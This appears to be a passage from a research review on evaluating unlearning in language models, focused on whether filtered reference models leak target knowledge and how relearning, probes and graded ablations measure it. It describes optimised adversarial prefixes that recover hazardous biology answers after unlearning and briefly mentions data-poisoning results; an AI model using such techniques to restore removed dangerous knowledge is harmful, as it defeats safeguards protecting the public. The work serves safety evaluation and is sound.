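Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, while beneficial capabilities were preserved. Roland and colleagues likewise found that filtered models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters performed similarly to unfiltered ones on the knowledge they were meant to retain. Such results are more reassuring when the tests of harmless knowledge cover subjects close to the filter's target.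 In the main experiment by Roland and colleagues, the other specialist subjects were cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so a virology filter could delete most of immunology without affecting any of them.

### The relearning figures

Shilov and colleagues also tested how fast the models relearned biology. They trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its biology loss fell to the unfiltered model's level. For comparison, they included a copy of the unfiltered model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts internal activations.

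| Model | Biology tokens needed | Relative to weak filter | Relative to strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 15% | 14% |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 100% | 92% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 108% | 100% |
| Gradient masking | 92 million | 108% | 100% |

RMU fails badly against either reference. It would pass only if the ideal reference relearned biology six or seven times faster than both filtered models did. The strict model is probably over-filtered, since it has to relearn chemistry along with biology, but nothing suggests an error that large. An evaluator can therefore report the failure without first deciding which filter is right.

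Whether gradient masking surpasses filtering depends on the reference. The gradient-masked model takes 350 training steps, which is 8% more than the weakly filtered model's 325 and the same number as the strictly filtered model. The 8% difference may be a single interval between measurements, since all four of the researchers' step counts are multiples of 25.

Even that margin disappears in a comparison that accounts for differences in general knowledge. The gradient-masked model is slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, and that alone might make it relearn more slowly. The researchers therefore used earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, at 8,500 of 9,689 steps for the weak filter and 8,000 for the strict one. At those points, the filtered models were about as good at general knowledge as the gradient-masked model, or slightly worse.

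Starting from there, the weakly filtered model needed about as many steps to relearn biology as the gradient-masked model did. So whether gradient masking beats the filtered reference or only equals it depends on when training stopped. During the first steps, the gradient-masked model relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one, which the researchers take as a sign that part of the removal was superficial.

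They say the method is as robust as strict filtering and slightly better than weak filtering, but they wouldn't expect it to outperform a perfect filter. In a separate bilingual experiment, where they knew every label, it performed almost as well as a perfect filter.

Roland and colleagues have since made a stronger claim for a related method, GRAM, which adds a removable module to the network for each dangerous subject. When all the text was correctly labelled, deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, the filter treated the unlabelled text as general and let it through, and GRAM removed much more than filtering did. They write that GRAM "beats data filtering", the method that researchers "typically treat as a gold standard". The result is useful to developers with incomplete labels, who would face the same choice.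 But the filtered model had trained on roughly half of the target data, so the result doesn't show that GRAM leaves less of the target knowledge than a good reference model would have. If the reference were over-filtered instead, the comparison could hide a real advantage of this kind.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A finer filter should remove less harmless knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this with medicine as the target and biology as the neighbouring subject to protect. It compared a classifier that flags individual tokens with one that flags whole documents, varying the threshold of each to remove between 3% and 50% of all training tokens. For each setting, it trained a 521-million-parameter model and measured the loss on medical and biological papers.

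At any given loss on medicine, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology. A token filter can therefore remove the same amount of the target subject from a reference model while leaving more of the neighbouring subject in place.

On test documents from the web, the document classifier reached an F1 score of 0.941, while the token classifier reached 0.894 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). The two scores measure different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they show why a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how much harmless text a filter removes. A document classifier can label every document correctly and still remove a whole page about farming because of one sentence about salmonella.

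The two filters differed even more in how much medical knowledge they removed. At 1.8 billion parameters, with each classifier at the threshold that gave its best F1 score, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. The model trained with the flagged tokens removed did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute. To bring the document filter closer to that result, an evaluator would have to lower its threshold and lose more biology knowledge.

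Even token filtering can remove too much. On multiple-choice questions, the token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no loss on science outside biology and medicine, but their biology scores fell slightly. Removing flagged tokens also breaks up the surrounding text, so the model has less context for learning the harmless words around them. The variant that leaves the flagged tokens visible avoids this, but the model may still learn something about what they mean.

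Very aggressive token filters made the models worse on everything. The paper argues that scale can make up for much of this, because a strict threshold removes nearly all of the medical text but only most of the related harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. If that holds, over-filtering would be less of a problem in a large reference model than in a small one, though the evidence comes from models of up to 521 million parameters. The same reasoning suggests that a large enough model could also learn medicine from any medical text the filter missed.

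### Topic and capability

Both classifiers select text by subject. The token-filtering paper acknowledges that this is a proxy for the real aim, which is to remove whatever makes a model better at medicine. Some medical text doesn't improve that ability, and some text that does improve it contains no medical knowledge. The paper maintains that the proxy works well at scale, and the fall in medical scores is evidence that the filter removes text that matters. The fall is weaker evidence that the filter spares other text, since a filter could produce the same fall while also discarding a great deal of medical text that never contributed to the ability.

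Any classifier would label a history of a vaccination campaign as medical, but reading it would hardly help anyone treat a patient. If an unlearning method is meant to remove a capability, the model should still know this history afterward. A reference model trained on data filtered by topic won't know it, however precisely the filter selects tokens, so the method will again appear to have removed too little.

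For future work, the paper suggests selecting data by its estimated influence on the capability, using methods that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. It also warns that filtering with a classifier is hard to get right for dual-use information, because the model's behaviour towards its users matters there, rather than its knowledge.

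## How can a reference model be tested for what it still knows?

An evaluator can't determine what a reference model knows from a description of its training data alone, so they have to test the model before comparing anything with it. They can reuse the tests for unlearned models, but instead of comparing the results with a reference model's, they have to compare them with chance, or with results on control questions or on facts the model couldn't have learned.

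### Asking in several formats

The same knowledge can produce very different scores depending on how a model has to answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested Zephyr-7B on the biology part of WMDP before and after unlearning with RMU. They also tested the unlearned model with an optimised prefix, a string of 100 tokens that a search program had chosen to bring back the lost answers. They scored each model on picking the right letter and on writing out the right answer:

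| Model | Picks the letter | Writes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 59.7% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 29.9% | 10.6% |
| Unlearned, with prefix | 53.9% | 26.3% |

The prefix recovers about 70% of the lost accuracy on letter answers but only 32% on written answers. An evaluator who used only one format would therefore get a much different estimate of how much knowledge was still recoverable, depending on which format they chose.

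Feng and colleagues also tried a measure based on memorisation. For each of the first 100 biology questions, they searched for the shortest string that would make a model give the right answer, and counted the question as a success if that string was short enough. When the models had to choose among four letters, the original model succeeded on 98% of the questions and a model unlearned with NPO on 86%. When they had to write out the answer, the original succeeded on 31% and the NPO model on 43%. So NPO seems to have removed knowledge when tested by multiple choice but added it when tested by written answers.

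They recommend reporting results for every format side by side. They also argue that if a model reproduces a text from a very short prompt, it has almost certainly memorised that text, but that a failure to reproduce it is inconclusive. If a reference model reproduced a text this way, that would be strong evidence of a leak.

Rewording the questions is an easier check. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases raised the scores of unlearned models tenfold. But however many formats an evaluator tries, the model may still have knowledge that would appear only in an untried format.

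### Separating knowledge from guessing

A reference can also score well without knowing anything about the target. To check for this on multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can show the model only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues did this with three other models to find questions with shortcuts, but the reference's own options-only score is a more useful baseline because models differ in how well they exploit cues. This baseline can still hide remaining knowledge if the reference uses what it knows about the target to judge which option is plausible.

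Written answers need a different control, such as comparing each reply about a *TOFU* author with the stored answer about another author. If the replies match the wrong author's answers almost as often as the right author's, most of the matches come from the template that all the biographies share.

The test needs a control because even a clean reference can appear to hold a lot of knowledge of the forget set. Dorna and colleagues combined four measures of memorisation into a score from 0 to 1, where higher means less knowledge of the forgotten *TOFU* authors. The retain model, which is a clean reference, scored only 0.31, while a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set scored 0.97.

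One of the four measures counts how many tokens of the stored answer a model predicts correctly, given the true text before each one. Any fluent model will get many of these right, especially short common words, which probably explains part of the low score. Requiring references to score close to 1 would reject a reference with no direct exposure to the target and favour a model that unlearning had pushed far past that reference.

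### Probes of internal representations

A probe tests for knowledge in the model's activations instead of its answers. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for models that take images as well as text. The evaluator freezes the model, records its activations on questions about the target, and trains a simple linear classifier to predict the answers from them. The evaluator then tests the classifier on questions about people who weren't in the classifier's training set. If it does better than the controls, the activations contain information about the target.

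The meaning of a positive result depends on the controls. If the target is an author's birthplace, for example, a classifier could learn to associate certain kinds of surname with Taiwan, and then predict the birthplace of an author the model has never encountered. Chen and colleagues therefore match the target and control examples by question type and answer frequency, train a second classifier on random labels, and run the same procedure on a model that never saw the target. When evaluators test the reference model itself, they need a substitute for that last control, such as a checkpoint from before any relevant training.

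Probes can also understate what a model knows. Dorna and colleagues took the activations from layer 11 of a 16-layer model and fed them into the output layer of a retain model. The resulting answers were so poor that nearly every metric scored perfectly or near-perfectly for robustness, so they left probing out of their final comparison. A low score on such a probe may only mean that the probe doesn't work. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

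*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* found that unlearning can bring a model closer to a retrained one in accuracy while moving its activations further away. Agreement with a trusted reference on a set of questions is therefore not enough to certify a second model as another reference. The difference in activations doesn't prove that the model has residual knowledge, though, because networks can produce the same answers in many ways.

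### Relearning as a test

A little training should bring back knowledge that is only hidden in a model, but knowledge the model never had has to be taught. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions. After further training on just five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples of harmless text are very unlikely to have taught it the answers to hundreds of questions.

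Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and made Korean the unlearning target. They trained the reference model, which had the same architecture, on only the English. In a parallel experiment with 300-million-parameter models, the target was multiplication and division, and they trained the reference on only addition, subtraction and English web text.

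They then trained the original model to imitate the reference's predictions on all of the data, including Korean, until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. Judged by behaviour alone, this was close to perfect unlearning. They also trained a randomly initialised model to imitate the same reference.

Finally, they trained all three models on the target for 500 steps. For Korean, this was about 8 million tokens, or 0.8% of what the original had been trained on. They repeated this with ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and measured performance every five steps. At each measurement they kept the best result across the learning rates, because a single badly chosen rate can make a model look resistant when it isn't.

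The student that started from the original model relearned the target much faster than the reference, in both experiments and at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights relearned at about the same speed as the reference. Both students had learned the same answers from the same teacher, so the difference must come from what the original model's weights still contained.

The random student also provides a check on the reference. It learned only from the reference's predictions, so if the reference had knowledge of Korean that didn't affect those predictions, the student wouldn't have inherited it and should have relearned Korean more slowly than the reference. Their similar speeds are evidence against such hidden knowledge, but they don't rule out knowledge that did affect the predictions, because the student would have copied it. The English web pages may well have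 contained some Korean phrases and a few multiplication tables, although Lee and colleagues define their reference as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

They also use the reference to grade other methods. In their main method, they unlearn the target, damage the weights with noise, and then repair the model by training it to imitate the unlearned version. They measure robustness as

$$\frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{reference}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

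where each $P$ is performance on the target after relearning. The result is 0 if the method is no better than ordinary unlearning and 1 if it matches the reference. They report that the strongest version matches it while using 60–80% of the compute.

This measure has the same form as the fraction forgotten, so a leak in the reference inflates it in the same way.

### When the test teaches the answers

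Feng and colleagues object that a test can add knowledge to a model that is then mistaken for leftover knowledge. To show that relearning can do this, they turned *TOFU* into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each fictional author, and used Phi-1.5, which was released before the benchmark existed. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. They expected no improvement because the facts about each author are invented, but accuracy rose significantly.

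The model had no hidden knowledge to recover. Feng and colleagues attribute its improvement to regularities throughout the benchmark. Practice with the question format could also explain some of the improvement, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues' models. In either case, an evaluator who saw the same improvement in a reference model might wrongly conclude that it had hidden knowledge.

They make a similar argument about optimised prefixes. They estimate that recording enough answers to get 55% on the WMDP biology test takes about 1,430 bits, and that a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. (The first figure is, if anything, too high, since guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right.) To test whether a prefix can supply answers in this way, they overtrained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the test questions, then used seven of the questions to search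 for a prefix that worked on that copy. Putting this prefix before the questions raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

This shows that a prefix can raise the score of a model that hasn't undergone unlearning. It's weaker evidence that the prefix contains answers. The string has room for them, but the search used only seven questions, so it's unlikely to have stored answers to the other thousand or more. The prefix may instead have helped a small model use what it already knew about biology. Either way, someone testing a reference can't tell from the higher score how much the model knew beforehand.

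A relearning test can also miss knowledge the model still has. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model using multiple-choice questions and another using ordinary documents, then retrained each on both kinds of text. Knowledge tended to come back with fewer examples when the retraining text had the same format as the unlearning text. A filtered reference has not been through unlearning, so there is no format to match, and the evaluator should try several.

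### Matched budgets and independent facts

Retraining a reference model to test what it still knows may teach it some of the answers. Giving a control model exactly the same training partly addresses this objection, because both models should learn those answers and only the difference between them counts. Chen and colleagues fix the number of examples, the number of steps, the learning rate and the parameters that may change, and compare recovery at each budget with that of a model that never saw the target. They don't accept high accuracy after unlimited retraining as evidence, because any capable model can eventually learn the material.

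The other part is to test on facts that can't be inferred from the training examples. Deeb and Roger (2024) do this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining an unlearned model on some of the facts it should have lost and testing it on others. Retraining restored most of the original accuracy on the second group, so the unlearning methods they tested had left much of the information in the weights.

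This design suits reference models particularly well because it doesn't require a cleaner reference. Suppose the target is a list of people's birthdays. One person's birthday reveals nothing about anyone else's, so if training on half the list improves a reference's answers about the other half, some of those birthdays must already have been stored in the reference. The evaluator can confirm that the halves are independent by repeating the test with invented people.

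Hazardous knowledge can rarely be split into independent halves. The steps of a laboratory procedure depend on one another, so a model that learns half of them may infer some of the rest. An evaluator can still select isolated details, such as a temperature or strain name, but a model could lack those and still understand the procedure well enough to be dangerous. *TOFU* has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since all the questions about an author have to go into the same half.

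### Grading the metrics with known models

All of these checks rely on a metric, which may be poor. Dorna and colleagues grade metrics by applying them to models whose training they control. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on all of *TOFU*, including the 400 questions about 20 authors that serve as the target. Ten of these models were trained on the target in its original wording, ten on a paraphrase of it, and ten on the target rewritten as biographies. Another 30 models were never trained on the true answers. Ten were trained only on the other authors, ten on those authors plus the target questions with wrong answers, and ten on those authors plus biographies of real celebrities.

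A metric's faithfulness is its AUC for separating the two groups, which is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. The truth ratio had the highest faithfulness, at 0.95, while ROUGE had 0.79.

The second grade is for robustness. Here, Dorna and colleagues take models that seem to have forgotten the target according to the metric, train them on it for one pass, and compare the rise in the metric with the rise for a retain model given the same training:

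$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise for the retain model}}{\text{rise for the unlearned model}},\ 1\right)$$

If the unlearned model's score rises much faster, the metric had probably missed hidden knowledge, and $R$ is low. The truth ratio scored only 0.43 on this test. Another test checks whether a metric's score rises when the model's weights are stored at lower precision, which can't add knowledge. The best metric across all the tests was extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest. It scored 0.92 for faithfulness and 0.68 for relearning.

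### How a faulty reference changes the grades

Both grades assume that the models without the target knowledge really lack it. Suppose that 10 of the 30 had picked up all of it by accident. A perfect metric would give those ten the same high scores as the models that are supposed to have the knowledge, and its AUC would fall to

$$\tfrac{20}{30} \times 1 + \tfrac{10}{30} \times 0.5 \approx 0.83$$

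A worse metric that happened to overlook the leaked knowledge could keep an AUC of 1 and rank above the perfect one.

A small leak shared equally by all 30 models would affect the AUC less, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But Dorna and colleagues also use the two groups to set the score below which a model counts as having forgotten the target. A shared leak would raise that threshold, so models that had kept some of the target could be counted as having forgotten it.

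The models trained on wrong answers may introduce the opposite error. They have learned to favor false statements about the authors, so they might score lower than a model that has no knowledge of them. That would make the groups easier to tell apart and the metrics look more faithful than they are.

With the robustness grade, the effect depends on whether the leak shows before relearning starts. In this invented example, the unlearned model's score always rises from 0.25 to 0.75:

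| Retain model | Before | After | Rise | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Leaky, knowledge hidden | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Leaky, knowledge visible | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

A metric that fails to detect the unlearned model's hidden knowledge should get a low grade. But if the retain model also has hidden knowledge, it relearns almost as fast, and the metric appears robust. Leaked knowledge that already shows in the retain model's first score doesn't have this effect, because it leaves the model less to gain from relearning. A larger visible leak would shrink that gain further, and even a good metric could get a low grade. It therefore helps to publish the retain model's scores before and after relearning, not only the ratio.

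### The same grades for models that read images

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues extended this grading to models that combine images and text. They graded 13 metrics using LLaVA-1.5-7B and a benchmark of personal profiles. Some of the metrics have close counterparts in Dorna and colleagues' comparison, and the grades are often very different:

| Metric | Faithfulness, text | Relearning, text | Faithfulness, images and text | Relearning, images and text |
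|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The truth ratio and ROUGE failed the relearning test badly in the earlier setting but got nearly perfect grades in the new one. The models, data and relearning procedures all differ between the two, so the cause isn't clear. The metrics may work better in the new setting. But a grade near 1 only means that the retain model's score rose about as much as the unlearned models' scores, which could also happen if the retain model relearned unusually fast or the unlearned models had little to recover.

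The results for unlearning methods give some reason to suspect the last of these. Chen and colleagues combine several measures into an overall forgetting score, where higher means more forgetting. The model trained on the target profiles scored 0.687, and the model trained without them 0.696. Eight of the ten unlearning methods scored higher than both, with a maximum of 0.781.

A gap of 0.009 between the two models is too small to use as a scale. By the usual formula, the top method would have forgotten more than 1,000% of what the reference lacks. Either the model trained on the target profiles learned very little from them, or the reference model can answer almost as well without them, or the combined score can't detect the difference. For some question types, the faithfulness grades suggest the third explanation. Accuracy separated models with and without the knowledge with an AUC of only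 0.60 on multiple-choice questions and 0.63 on fill-in-the-blank questions.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had the highest faithfulness of any metric, 0.99. Like *TOFU*'s forget quality, it measures similarity to a retain-only model, so models trained without the target were always likely to do well on it. If the retain-only model were leaky, models with the same leak would still match it, and the AUC could stay high even though the metric no longer reflected what the models know.

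## Can the bias be measured by leaving known amounts of the data in?

Testing a reference model may reveal that target data leaked into its training, but the evaluator also needs to know how much the leak changes the result of an unlearning evaluation. One way to measure this is a graded-filtering ablation. The evaluator trains several reference models that differ only in how much target data was deliberately left in, then repeats the evaluation against each.

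### The procedure

Let $q$ be the share of the target data left in the training set, so that $q=0$ is a perfect filter and $q=1$ is no filter. The evaluator trains a reference model at each of a few values of $q$. Most of these values should be small, because any serious filter leaves only a small share of the data behind. It also helps to include each smaller sample in the next larger one, so that two references don't differ just because they got different documents.

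Removing target data shortens the training set, which makes it hard to keep everything else equal. If every model trains for one pass, those with less target data get fewer training steps. If the evaluator replaces the removed data with other text, those models train on more text about harmless subjects. Shilov and colleagues accepted the first problem in the experiment described below and the second in their Wikipedia experiment. Neither should matter much when the target makes up a tiny part of the data.

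The evaluator then gives every reference the same test of target knowledge, plots the score $R(q)$ against $q$, and extends the curve to $q=0$ to estimate what a clean reference would score. Finally, the evaluator judges each unlearning method against every point on the curve and against the estimate. If the verdict on a method is the same in all of these comparisons, it doesn't depend on the leak.

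### An example with invented numbers

In a made-up example, suppose the original model scores 60 on the target, method A lowers the score to 38, and method B lowers it to 31. Suppose also that the reference models' scores follow $R(q) = 30 + 30\sqrt{q}$, which the evaluator doesn't know.

| Target data left in | Reference score | Forgotten by A | Forgotten by B | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
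| 16% | 42 | 122% | 161% | A |
| 9% | 39 | 105% | 138% | A |
| 4% | 36 | 92% | 121% | A |
| 1% | 33 | 81% | 107% | B |
| 0% (nobody can train it) | 30 | 73% | 97% | B |

On a one-sided score, method A passes against the two references with the most target data left in and fails against the others. Method B passes against all four references that the evaluator can train and fails only against the clean one, by one point. On a two-sided score, the ranking of A and B flips when about 2.25% of the target data is left in, where the reference scores halfway between them.

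To estimate the last row, the evaluator might draw a straight line through two references at $q_1 < q_2$ and see where it meets $q=0$:

$$\hat R(0) = \frac{q_2 R(q_1) - q_1 R(q_2)}{q_2 - q_1}$$

The models at 9% and 16% give an estimate of 35.1, those at 4% and 9% give 33.6, and those at 1% and 4% give 32.0. The correct value is 30. Each estimate is closer to it than the uncorrected value from the cleaner of its two models, but even with the best estimate, A appears to have forgotten 79% instead of 73%, and B wrongly passes. The estimates also keep falling as the points move towards zero, which suggests that a straight line is the wrong shape.

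### Spanish left in the children's stories

How much this matters depends on how real curves bend. The most direct evidence comes from Shilov and colleagues, who trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. The English stories came from the TinyStories dataset, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku translated them into Spanish. Spanish was the target, and because the researchers had made the Spanish text themselves, they knew the correct label of every story and could hide a chosen share of the Spanish from the filter.

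The hidden stories stayed in the training data along with all the English. The researchers then measured each model's loss on Spanish stories it hadn't seen, where a higher loss means less knowledge of Spanish. They report that the filtered model's loss "drops quickly" when even a few Spanish stories get past the filter.

A model trained on no Spanish gives Spanish words extremely low probabilities. A handful of stories could correct this, and so produce the fall, without teaching the model much Spanish. To guard against this, the researchers adjusted every finished model before measuring it. They used text in both languages to fit one number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, so that even the perfectly filtered model had some information about which Spanish tokens are common. The fall that remains should mostly reflect the use of Spanish words in context.

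Even a small share of missed stories can amount to a lot of text. The Spanish half of the data came to 718 million tokens, compared with 466 million for the English half, because the tokeniser was built for English and breaks Spanish words into more pieces. A filter that missed 1% of the Spanish would therefore let through about 7 million tokens. In this experiment, a 1% miss rate was enough to make a filtered model differ from a clean one, and O'Brien and colleagues report twice that rate for their blocklist.

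### Why a straight line corrects too little

If the loss falls fastest near $q=0$ and then levels off, the curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. Write $L(q)$ for the loss. Since $q_1$ lies between 0 and $q_2$, convexity gives

$$L(q_1) \le \frac{q_2 - q_1}{q_2}\,L(0) + \frac{q_1}{q_2}\,L(q_2)$$

and rearranging gives

$$L(0) \ge \frac{q_2 L(q_1) - q_1 L(q_2)}{q_2 - q_1}$$

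Since the right-hand side is the straight-line estimate, the estimate can never exceed the clean model's true loss, and it falls below that loss whenever the curve bends. The estimated reference then still appears to have some knowledge of Spanish, so an unlearning method compared with it still looks better than it should. In the invented example, a higher score means more knowledge, so the same error makes the estimate too high instead of too low.

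A curve fits better than a straight line, but the power law researchers often use for loss, $L = aq^{-b}$, goes to infinity as the amount of data $q$ approaches zero. Adding a constant inside the power, $L = a(q+q_0)^{-b}$, keeps the loss finite. The fit then needs at least three references, and the estimated loss at $q = 0$ depends heavily on $q_0$, which only the references closest to zero can determine.

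Not every target should produce such a curve. A language has a lot of shared structure, so the words and grammar a model learns from the first stories help it with all the others. Learning one person's birthday doesn't help with the next, so if the target is a list of birthdays and the evaluator leaves a tenth of them in, the reference should learn about a tenth of them, and a straight line is reasonable. Hazardous biology is probably somewhere in between, since it includes both isolated details and principles that apply widely.

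Noise limits what any of these corrections can do. If each reference score has an independent standard error of 1.6 points, roughly the sampling error on the robust set of 868 biology questions, the estimate from the models at 1% and 4% has a standard error of

$$1.6 \times \frac{\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2}}{4-1} \approx 2.2$$

The correction it supports, from 33 down to 32, is smaller than that error. Using the models at 1% and 16% instead reduces the error to 1.7 points but raises the estimate to 32.4, further from the true value.

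### Converting a score into an amount of data

The same curve can also measure how much a model has learned, in units of training data. Shilov and colleagues used it to evaluate selective gradient masking, their method of confining the target to a removable part of the network. They trained ordinary models on all of the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, then looked up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to match a gradient-masked model's Spanish loss.

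In one run, 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, so the masked model trained on 144 million tokens of it with no restriction on where the knowledge went. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They call the second number divided by the first leakage, which here is about 0.7%. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. An ordinary filtered model has a leakage of 100% by definition, because it learns freely from whatever the filter misses.

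An evaluator could do the same with a suspect reference and report that it behaves like a model that saw, say, a million tokens of the target. This is safer than extending the curve to zero, because the researchers interpolate between the two nearest models on the curve, which keeps the answer within the range they tested.

The conversion assumes that the suspect reference is otherwise like the models on the curve. If its filter also removed related harmless text, that removal will raise its loss on the target too, and the lookup will underestimate the leak. For biology, where a strict filter also removes chemistry text, this could hide a good part of the leak.

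### Partial labels in gradient routing

The design goes back to *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the technique that gradient masking refines. Gradient routing controls which parts of a network each piece of training data can change. The researchers trained models with 28 million parameters on children's stories. They defined the target as any story containing the words "forest", "tree" or "woodland", or their plurals, which covered 20% of the data.

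Their own method adds extra neurons to the network, steers what the model learns from the target stories into those neurons, deletes them after training, and repairs the damage with a little more training on the other stories. They compared this with data filtering and with RMU. They varied the share of target stories that were labelled and treated the unlabelled ones as harmless. Each setting had at least five training runs, so the results have confidence intervals.

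With every story labelled, RMU had the highest loss on the target stories, above the filtered model. Further training on just 64 target stories reversed most of RMU's effect, and the filtered model was the most resistant to relearning. When any labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the target knowledge than filtering did, both before and after this retraining, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

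Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption. In their account, training on the labelled stories builds up features in the extra neurons. The model also uses those features on unlabelled stories about trees, which reduces the pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere. Filtering has no such mechanism. The comparison made routing look very good, but part of the gap at each step comes from the filtered model getting leakier, so that model is not a fixed reference.

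Later work kept the design and mostly used it for the same purpose, to show that a new method tolerates bad labels. Shilov and colleagues mention Redirection for Erasing Memory, a method by Schoepf and colleagues that moves unwanted knowledge into added neurons after training and still worked when only half of the harmful examples had been found. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels when they compared their removable modules with filtering. Both kinds of experiment produce references with a known leak, which is most of what the graded ablation needs. The missing step is to re-evaluate an ordinary unlearning method against each of these references.

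### The filter's own misses

In the stories experiments, $q=0$ really was zero, because the researchers had defined or created the target. With web text, the evaluator can put back only documents that the filter caught. If the filter misses a share $m$ of the target, and the evaluator puts back a share $s$ of what it caught, the true amount left in is

$$q = m + (1-m)s$$

The evaluator chooses $s$ but doesn't know $m$. Extending the curve to $s=0$ gives the score of a model that still trained on everything the filter missed.

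This also changes how the curve looks. In the invented example, with a perfect filter, putting back 1% of the target raises the reference's score from 30 to 33. With a filter that had already missed 2%, the score starts at 34.2, and putting back 1% raises it only to 35.2. The steep part of the curve lies to the left of zero, where nobody can measure it. An evaluator who saw the gentle slope might conclude that small leaks hardly matter, when the reference had already learned the easy part from the documents the filter missed.

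One could estimate $m$ separately by having people or a stronger classifier label a random sample of the documents that passed the filter, but for a rare subject the sample has to be very large. If one in 5,000 of those documents is about the target, a sample of 10,000 will contain about two. O'Brien and colleagues' recall figure can't replace this sampling, because it provides little evidence about recall on web pages.

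### Missed documents are not a random sample

The bilingual experiment hid Spanish stories at random, so the ones that got through were typical of the rest. A real filter misses particular kinds of documents, such as those that avoid technical terms or mention the subject only in passing. These may teach a model more or less than a typical target document does, and the random ablation doesn't measure the difference. If they teach less, a correction based on their share overstates the bias.

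A more realistic ablation would put documents back in the order a filter is likely to miss them, starting with those the classifier was least sure about. Varying the filter's threshold does something similar, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trained its 521-million-parameter models that way. But a looser threshold lets through more harmless text as well as more of the target, so a change in the verdict could come from either.

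Shilov and colleagues show how to separate the effect of leaked data from the effect of over-filtering. In a further version of the bilingual experiment, they independently varied the share of Spanish that the filter caught and the share of English that it removed by mistake. This produced a grid of models, with the leak varying along one side and the over-filtering along the other. Any real classifier follows a path across this grid as its threshold changes. Gradient masking left less knowledge of Spanish in the model than filtering did almost everywhere on the grid except where the filter caught every Spanish story.

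They still chose the errors at random. A filter that confuses Spanish with English would probably mislabel stories full of names or stories that mix the two languages, and those aren't spread evenly through the data.

### Does the curve hold for larger models?

Most of the evidence comes from very small models, and there are reasons to expect either a steeper or a flatter curve for larger ones. Shilov and colleagues expect it to be steeper, because larger models learn more from each example and so could learn more from a few missed documents. They also cite work on data poisoning by Souly and colleagues, in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. Training sets grow with the models, so a constant number of documents is a shrinking share of the data, which makes the raw amount of target text a better horizontal axis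 than $q$ for comparing model sizes. However, poisoned documents are designed to change a model's behaviour, and a stray paragraph about virology has much less effect.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* doesn't contradict this, although it found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The paper compares each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Larger filtered models still had lower loss on medical text, but their loss fell more slowly with scale than the unfiltered models' did. The resulting wider gap between the original and the reference means that a leak of a given size distorts the fraction forgotten less, but it doesn't help determine whether the reference is clean.

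The amount of training matters as well as model size. *How much can we forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that individual examples can have a significant effect in Chinchilla training, which balances model size against data at about 20 tokens per parameter. In the much longer training runs of many recent models, individual examples quite likely don't matter. The bilingual models followed the Chinchilla recipe, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, so a missed document may have affected them less than the small-model curve suggests.

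### Cheaper versions

Each point on the curve requires a training run. One of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 50,000 times as much compute as one of the bilingual models, by the usual approximation that training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Nobody is likely to train ten models of that size, with repeats, to correct an unlearning score by a few points.

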